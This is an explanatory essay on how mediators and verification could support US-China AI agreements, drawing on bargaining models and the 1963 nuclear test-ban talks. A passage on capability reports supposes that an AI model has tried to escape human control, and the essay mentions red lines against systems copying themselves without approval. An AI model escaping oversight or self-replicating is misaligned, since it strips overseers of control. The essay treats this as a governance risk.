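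The evidence on bias has a similar problem. Kydd's theory implies that a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from the side it favours. He cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator. But many of the mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats on their allies. Bernd Beber pointed out in 2012 that selection effects arise because mediators choose their disputes and the parties choose whom to accept. Comparisons will make biased mediators look too good relative to neutral ones if friendly great powers step in only when a settlement is already close, or if neutral bodies get the disputes that nobody else wants.

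Fey and Ramsay analyzed 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped. Fey and Ramsay also describe an experiment in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and discuss options made agreement more likely, but only mediators who could also reward and punish shortened the crisis and improved its outcome.

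### A mediator that knows only what it is told

Kydd assumes that the mediator already has information. A neutral host between Washington and Beijing might know only what the two governments told it. In that case the problem of cheap talk returns, because a state willing to bluff its rival will also mislead the mediator.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when the unknown is a state's cost of fighting, a mediator who knows only what the states tell it cannot produce an outcome that they could not have reached by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's bias and however many private meetings it holds. In their example, country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, and country 1 would make a better offer if it knew the cost was 0.1. If the mediator passes on what country 2 says, a country with the high cost will claim the low one to get the better offer. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself,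 country 2 has no reason to lie, but country 1 learns nothing.

Hörner and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a model in which each side is unsure of the other's strength rather than its cost of fighting. If B learns that a war would hurt A badly, B knows how hard it can push, but its own payoff from fighting stays the same. B expects to gain more from a war if it learns that A is weak, so it may reject a bargain it would otherwise have accepted. A mediator can therefore help by keeping B uncertain about A's strength. Claims about AI capability mostly concern strength, so this model fits them better than Fey and Ramsay's, which fits claims about resolve, such as how much economic damage a government would bear to avoid a limit on its chips.

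Fey and Ramsay accept that fact-finding can help when the dispute is about the chance of winning. In 1990 Robert Gates, an American official, visited India and Pakistan during a crisis. He shared evidence that neither country had supplied, findings from US intelligence and war games which suggested that neither would benefit from a war.

### A recommendation that hides part of the truth

This example applies the model of Hörner and colleagues to numbers close to those used earlier. Each side has a 40 per cent chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.7, equal sides are equally likely to win, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. When a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 and the weak side's is 0.2. When equal sides fight, each has an expected payoff of 0.4.

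Each side privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator has announced in advance how it will respond.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 60:40 in favour of the strong side three times in four, and an equal split otherwise |
| Both strong | Recommends an equal split three times in eight, and otherwise quits, so they fight |

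A weak side gains nothing by claiming to be strong. If its rival is also weak, the lie raises what it gets on average from 0.5 to 0.575. But if its rival is strong, the mediator may quit, and the lie lowers what it gets from 0.425 to about 0.31. Weighted by how likely each type of rival is, it expects 0.47 whether it lies or tells the truth.

A strong side could get 0.6 by fighting a weak rival, so it will accept an equal split only if it does not know that its rival is weak. The mediator's rule keeps it from knowing. The chance that its rival is weak and the mediator recommends an equal split is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. The chance that its rival is strong and the mediator recommends the same is 0.4 × 0.375, also 0.15. A strong side that hears the recommendation therefore thinks its rival is as likely to be strong as weak, and expects 0.5 from fighting, the same as from the split. Conflict occurs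 only when both sides are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the two sides exchange the same reports openly. A strong side that hears its rival admit weakness will insist on 0.6 every time. Claiming strength then pays better, so the talks must punish it more severely to keep weak sides honest. When both sides claim to be strong, the talks have to collapse five times in six, and the chance of conflict rises to 13.3 per cent. If the two sides exchanged no information, they could do no better than 40 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from talking at all. (Talk works here, unlike in the earlier example, because a claim of strength now makes a breakdown more likely.)

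In Hörner and colleagues' model, a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. Mediation works better than simple direct talks when conflict would be very destructive, or when strong rivals are neither too common nor too rare.

### Whether a mediator would really walk out

The mediator in the example must sometimes quit when it could have made peace. Two strong sides would both accept an equal split, since each would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from fighting. But the mediator has to let them fight five times in eight, or weak sides would claim to be strong. Kydd doubts that a real mediator who wanted to prevent conflict would do this. Hörner and colleagues say there is evidence that mediators and disputants recognise the value of being able to quit, but concede that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may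 do no better than direct talks.

The two governments could build the commitment into a computer program whose code they both agree on. They could run it in a sealed machine of the kind proposed for testing models, which would erase their reports afterwards. But the governments could still resume talks soon after the program ended them. If both expected to do so, the prospect of the program ending the talks would not deter either government.

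Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a computer mediator that followed the best rule from the model. Participants were significantly more honest with the mediator than with each other, and more willing to admit weakness, but they did not reach peace more often.

Part of the explanation is that hiding information works only if nearly everyone is honest. In the example above, suppose one weak side in twenty claims to be strong. A strong side that is advised to split equally should then think its rival slightly more likely to be weak than strong, so it does slightly better by fighting. If every strong side did so, conflict would occur about 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. The mediator could allow for such lies by recommending an equal split to unequal sides one time in five instead of one in four. To keep weak sides honest, it would then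 have to quit two times in three when both sides claimed to be strong. If everyone was honest, conflict would rise only to 10.7 per cent. That increase seems acceptable, although Casella and colleagues also found no gain in peace when the best rule did not require hiding anything. The same rule can lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, some much less peaceful than others.

### Whether mediation encourages arming

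A state that expects mediation may prepare for it by arming. Adam Meirowitz and co-authors studied this problem in 2019, using a model in which states first choose whether to become strong. Direct talks make a given dispute less likely to end in war, but they can also make strength more valuable in negotiations. In the model, the second effect is large enough that offering direct talks leads to more war overall. According to Casella and colleagues, Meirowitz and co-authors found that mediation that hides information was the only arrangement that did not increase arming and conflict.

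Hiding information reduces the incentive to arm. By the numbers above, a strong side expects 0.067 more than a weak one with open reports, but only 0.05 more with the mediator, because the mediator sometimes gives a weak side an equal share against a strong rival. In AI talks, arming might mean rushing to finish a large training run before a negotiating round. Casella and colleagues advise caution because the arrangement that looks best for discouraging arming also proved fragile in their experiment.

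### Scientists and neutral hosts in AI talks

Public accounts of the 2026 talks between the United States and China describe direct meetings and mention no mediator. Neither government has announced that it gives confidential reports on its AI capabilities to a third party. There are, however, unofficial meetings and some countries with experience as hosts.

Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, such as that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international funding of research on safety and verification. The participants do not speak for their governments, and their statements are not binding. But they can learn which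 dangers the other side's experts take seriously and try out proposals that officials would not yet want to make.

Kydd's argument suggests another use for these meetings. If a Chinese scientist comes home and reports that American laboratories are seriously worried about losing control of their models, officials in Beijing have more reason to believe it than if they heard it from an American diplomat or a neutral envoy, because the scientist is on their side. The same goes for an American scientist reporting to Washington. But a scientist who fears a catastrophe and wants cooperation above all is less credible, as a mediator who wants peace above all would be, because officials will expect the same warning whatever the scientist saw. Scientists also cannot report on secret military systems that their foreign colleagues have never seen or may not discuss.

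Singapore and Switzerland are plausible hosts. Singapore helped lead the joint tests of AI agents, and in 2025 it convened researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It also hosted the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Switzerland, which has carried messages between Washington and Tehran for decades. But a host's neutrality depends on whether the parties see it as neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions over Ukraine in 2022, Russia said it no longer considered the country neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow.

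Neither country has an obvious way to learn what the most secret American and Chinese systems can do. A better-informed mediator would have to overcome the problem Haig had. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, knows a good deal about American models, but Beijing would expect Britain to favour Washington. The two governments could instead use two envoys, each from a country that one side considers friendly. Each envoy could warn that side about the other's strength, but China's envoy would still need to know something about American systems that Beijing did not.

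### What a mediator could do with capability reports

Neither government wants to be the first to disclose a test result, and a mediator could solve this problem even without technical access or expertise. Each government could give a sealed report to a Swiss or Singaporean office, which would release both at once. But one government might hand over something trivial, and only a technically competent office could check beforehand that the two reports were comparable.

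The same limit appears when a mediator reveals answers only if both sides say yes. Suppose each government privately tells the mediator whether one of its models has tried to escape human control. A government that has had no such incident learns nothing about its rival by honestly saying no. It could learn its rival's answer by falsely saying yes, because the mediator's announcement would then depend only on that answer. To stop this, the mediator would have to see evidence of an incident before counting a yes.

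Claims of restraint are even harder for a mediator to handle. The rule in the worked example deters exaggeration because a claim of strength makes a breakdown more likely. But every government will report that it has kept to a limit, whether or not it has, so these reports give the mediator no basis for treating a cheat differently from an honest government. Making every report of compliance risky would punish honest governments too. The mediator therefore needs evidence from a verifier, or the right to examine evidence itself.

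Private meetings may also help when a government has not worked out what it wants. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties and privately helps each one discover how much a settlement is worth to it. They find that this process can always reach an efficient settlement, while a single round of reports and proposals cannot. This could matter for AI, since a government may not know how much a limit on training would set back its companies or armed forces. But the mediator would need staff who understood AI development well enough to help the government find out.

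An office that held confidential reports from both countries would also be an exceptional target for spies. Washington and Beijing would each have to trust that the other could not break in, and few small states could guarantee that. The safest design would store as little information as possible. The office could ask for one answer to one agreed question, use it in that day's recommendation, and destroy it while both sides watched. This would protect secrets well, but the mediator would have no record to check if a government later changed its account.

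## How much certainty is enough to sign

Even after all the agreed checks on a rival's AI, some chance of undetected cheating will remain, and a government has to decide how much it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington wanted to inspect seven suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would allow two or three.

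### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. At a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing in March 1963, published as *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), American officials explained the number of inspections they wanted. The United States had asked for 20 when it estimated that the Soviet Union had about 420 relevant tremors a year. Better data cut the estimate to about 170, and cutting 20 in the same proportion gives eight. The comparison is rough, because the old proposal allowed inspections only of larger tremors and the new one also covered smaller ones.

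The science did not require exactly seven inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, privately thought six would be acceptable. He also thought the Soviets could probably hide one test or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series.

Officials told the Senate that 30 to 40 Soviet tremors a year looked really suspicious. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 35, including any hidden tests, and that inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test. The last column assumes six hidden tests in a year, because American weapon designers thought a new fusion device would need six or eight tests to become even a limited weapon.

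| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 44% |
| 7 | 20% | 77% |
| 10 | 29% | 89% |

Neither side's proposed number of inspections, three or seven, would have reliably caught a single test, but seven would have made a series of tests much riskier to attempt than three. The real odds of detection would have been better, since inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and used other intelligence.

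The Soviet offer of two or three inspections had a different basis. Khrushchev wrote that inspection was unnecessary and that he was making the concession solely to reach agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested that Moscow saw inspections as a one-sided concession, because it could learn enough about an open society like the United States without them. Khrushchev also believed that Washington had already accepted his figure. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

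The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections and leave the details for later, but Washington first wanted to know who would choose which tremors to inspect, who would be on the teams and how large an area they could search. Rusk said that even a hundred badly arranged inspections would give no assurance.

In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota of inspections spread over several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), gave the figure as 30 inspections over seven years. That averages about four a year, but the United States could have used ten in a suspicious year and saved the rest.

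Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. The negotiators then took only ten days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspections to detect cheating. They left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support for the treaty partly by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests.

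### The American standard

Rusk told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that an effective test ban had to meet three requirements. Verification had to deter cheating, any undetected violation had to be too small to change the military balance much, and the United States had to be ready if the Soviet Union left the treaty. He did not require certainty, since he thought no system could be foolproof.

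Later US officials kept much of this reasoning. Paul Nitze, who negotiated on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, defined "effective" verification as detecting any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the US standard similarly.

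The standard depends on the weapon and on how quickly the other side can respond. A secret AI model might matter far more than an extra warhead, or it might be no better than models the other side already has. Applying the standard to AI requires first estimating how much advantage a hidden model would give and how long the other side would take to match it or defend against it.

A government may also sign without meeting the standard. According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, officials should admit when effective verification is out of reach, but the United States can still pursue the agreement if it serves American interests. The great powers belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, although it still has no standing verification system.

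### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the test-ban disputes in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) and in a later book. According to Daley's summary, she argues that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Instruments have detection limits and known rates of false alarms, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

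A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of it made the ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Both sides were arguing about real physics, but they could not determine from the physics how much risk to take.

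Some objections were much weaker. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled that the military had warned of Soviet tests behind the moon. Senator William Fulbright complained at the 1963 hearing that people who wanted more inspections were seen as patriots and people who would accept fewer were seen as soft on communism. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

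Supporters of an agreement can also misuse the evidence by treating a risk as acceptable because they want the deal. One useful safeguard is to make both camps name a standard before they see the results, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of a certain size within two months. They can still change their minds later, but the change will be more obvious.

### What an alarm means

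Suppose 5 per cent of cases are violations, and a check catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases. Of 1,000 cases, 50 are violations, and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 950 compliant cases, so only about 49 per cent of flagged cases are violations.

How confident an official should be after a flag depends heavily on their prior beliefs. An official who thinks half of all cases are violations should be 95 per cent sure after a flag, while one who thinks only one in a hundred is a violation should be 15 per cent sure. Two honest officials could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether to accuse the rival.

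A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it is equally accurate and also raises a flag, the chance of a violation rises from 49 to about 95 per cent. But requiring both flags reduces the share of violations caught from 90 to 81 per cent. A second check also helps little if both make the same mistake. For example, two power sensors might both flag a weather forecasting program as AI training.

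Governments should treat a first alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Under the American test-ban proposal, a suspicious tremor would lead to a request for an explanation and perhaps an inspection. An AI agreement that went straight from a sensor reading to sanctions would punish honest states about as often as cheats.

### Detecting a run in time

Suppose monitors have a 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a secret training run. Their chance of missing it for *n* months is 0.8ⁿ, so they catch a three-month run 49 per cent of the time and a six-month run 74 per cent of the time. But they also need time to confirm the finding and get the run stopped. The last column of the table assumes that this takes two months.

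| Length of the run | Detected before it ends | Detected at least two months before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 59% |
| 12 months | 93% | 89% |

The deadline matters because anyone with the finished model can copy it in hours. Inspectors can watch a state destroy an illegal missile, but a state that deletes an illegal model in front of them may have kept a copy.

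Better training methods would also make monitoring less useful. If they cut a six-month run to three months on the same chips, the chance of detecting it in time falls from 59 to 20 per cent, even though the monitors are as good as before.

The formula assumes that monitors have the same chance of finding a secret site every month. In practice, a site that escapes notice in its first month may be well hidden. Suppose half of all secret sites are impossible to detect and monitors have a 40 per cent monthly chance of finding each of the others. They still catch 20 per cent of runs in the first month, but only 48 per cent of six-month runs, rather than the 74 per cent the formula predicts. A government that applied its monitors' early success rate to later months would overestimate its chance of catching a long run.

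### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Game theorists have studied how inspectors should use a limited number of visits. If inspectors always came, a state would never cheat, and the visits would look wasted. If inspectors then stopped coming, the state would cheat. No fixed choice works for either side once the other expects it, so each does best by choosing at random, with the right probabilities.

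In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a problem much like the test ban. An inspector can make a few inspections over a series of events, and a state wants to cheat once without being inspected. In the smallest case, there are two events and one inspection, and the state loses as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected. The inspector should then inspect the first event with probability one-third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the inspector always inspected the first event, the state would be free to cheat at the second.

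Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, made a similar point to the Senate. He said the right to inspect any of the 170 tremors was a deterrent "because the fellow doesn't know which one you are going to pick".

Inspectors can come less often if the penalty for cheating is heavier. Suppose a state gains *g* from cheating and loses *L* if penalized, and an inspection always exposes a violation. If detection also takes away the gain, the state has no reason to cheat when the chance of inspection is at least *g* / (*g* + *L*). If the state keeps the gain, as it might keep a copied model, the chance must be at least *g* / *L*.

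| Penalty compared with the gain | Inspection rate needed if detection removes the gain | Inspection rate needed if the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% | No rate is enough |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 25% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 11% |

Late detection hardly matters if penalties are very large, but it matters a great deal if they are small. Other countries have few ways to impose a large penalty on the United States or China, so an agreement between the two would depend heavily on detecting violations early.

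Raising the penalty may not reduce cheating if inspectors can change their plans freely. Suppose a visit lowers the inspectors' payoff by 1 and catching a violation raises it by 20. They are willing to decide at random whether to visit only if the state cheats 5 per cent of the time, whatever the penalty. With a heavier penalty, they visit less often and the state cheats just as much. They can avoid this by publicly committing to a visit rate slightly above the minimum needed to deter cheating. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who applied inspection games to nuclear safeguards and arms control, also studied cases where the inspector mainly wants to detect a violation quickly.

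### After detection

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what a government would do once it had detected a violation. He argued that a potential cheat cares less about being detected than about what happens next. The injured government may be slow to act because the evidence is ambiguous, its allies disagree, or its leaders do not want to admit that their treaty has failed.

Experience supports him. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration in 1992, but it still tested a nuclear bomb 14 years later. Writers quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) add that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring or defeating a state that chose to break the rules.

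Rusk's answer was to stay ready to resume testing. This response needs no court, ally or United Nations vote, and it takes away part of the cheat's advantage. A country that has agreed to limit AI training could likewise keep its chips and staff ready to start again. But a rival might see these preparations as a plan to break the agreement, and a restart would come too late if the cheat was already using its new model to speed up its research.

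Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on a series of responses, such as extra inspections and then a suspension of access to each other's markets. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. If an alarm was ambiguous, the accuser would then need to prove only that the rival had turned inspectors away. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and would have its members disrupt forbidden AI projects if sanctions and other pressure failed. Threatening a nuclear power with this might be more dangerous than the violation.

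### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks that the problems of spying, uncertainty and domestic politics make each other worse. A state limits inspectors' access because it fears spying, and its rival, now less certain, asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which only more access could meet. New training methods could speed up this cycle by making old checks obsolete.

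The test-ban talks only partly fit this account. Soviet fear of spying limited access, and American critics used the remaining doubt. But the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, so better monitoring brought the two sides closer for a while. The talks broke down when Moscow withdrew its offer, not because Washington kept asking for more. Negotiators then reached a treaty by leaving out the tests that needed inspections.

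New START is a stronger counterexample. Thielmann (2010) judged in *New START Verification* that the treaty would give the same high confidence as the first START treaty, with more focused methods. By then the two countries had been inspecting each other for 15 years and knew fairly well what inspectors needed to see. This suggests that a working agreement can reverse the loop, because each side learns which access it can safely give and which it can do without.

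These cases are all agreements that governments reached, so they can't show how many others the loop prevented. They also concern weapons that changed slowly. Daley's description therefore seems better as a warning about a first AI agreement than as a rule about arms control. He would try to slow the loop by having independent experts test claims about possible evasion, using threats both sides agreed on beforehand. The experts would disclose their funding and publish the range of uncertainty, even if the methods had to stay secret. A critic who wanted more access would then have to show that a tested method of cheating required it.

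### A warning, a cap or a halt

The certainty a government needs also depends on what it would give up under the agreement. Daley's main example is a warning arrangement, in which each country declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to limit its AI. A cap would limit the size of training runs or the level of capability. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would stop progress towards superintelligence.

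Let *K* be the value of the agreement to a government if its rival complies, *X* its value if the rival cheats undetected, and *N* the value of having no agreement. The government should sign if the chance of undetected cheating is no more than

(*K* − *N*) / (*K* − *X*)

The values in the table are only illustrations.

| Agreement | *K* | *X* | *N* | Highest acceptable chance of undetected cheating |
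|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | −1 | 0 | 67% |
| Cap | 4 | −6 | 0 | 40% |
| Halt, if an AI race seems fairly safe | 10 | −90 | 0 | 10% |
| Halt, if an AI race seems very dangerous | 10 | −90 | −50 | 60% |

The limit applies to the chance that the rival tries to cheat and succeeds, not the chance that monitors would miss an attempt. If a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will try, a limit of 10 per cent requires monitors to catch at least two-thirds of attempts.

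Governments need the least certainty to sign a warning arrangement, because one that is deceived will have kept developing its own AI and lost only some time to prepare. Monitoring still has to be quick, since a warning that arrives after the training run is useless. The arrangement is also less useful to a country that expects a lasting lead, because warning its rival would weaken that lead.

Under a cap, a government that obeys could fall behind one that cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A hidden training run might therefore be tolerable if it gained the cheater a few weeks, but not if it gained a year. Negotiators can reduce the danger by setting the cap well below the level they fear, so a small violation does little harm.

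A single missed training run would do the most damage to a halt, and a halt's low limits on training make such a run easier to hide. A halt therefore seems to need near certainty, though the last two rows of the table show why people can disagree about this. Two governments with the same evidence about monitoring could reach opposite decisions, because one that thinks an unrestrained race could end in human extinction may reasonably accept far more risk of cheating than one that thinks the race is safe and expects to win it.

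If both governments started with a warning arrangement, they could measure how often their monitors missed declared runs or raised false alarms before relying on the same tools for a cap. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their halt. But they warn that monitoring may become harder as chips spread and AI speeds up research, so the evidence may get worse while a government waits for it to improve.
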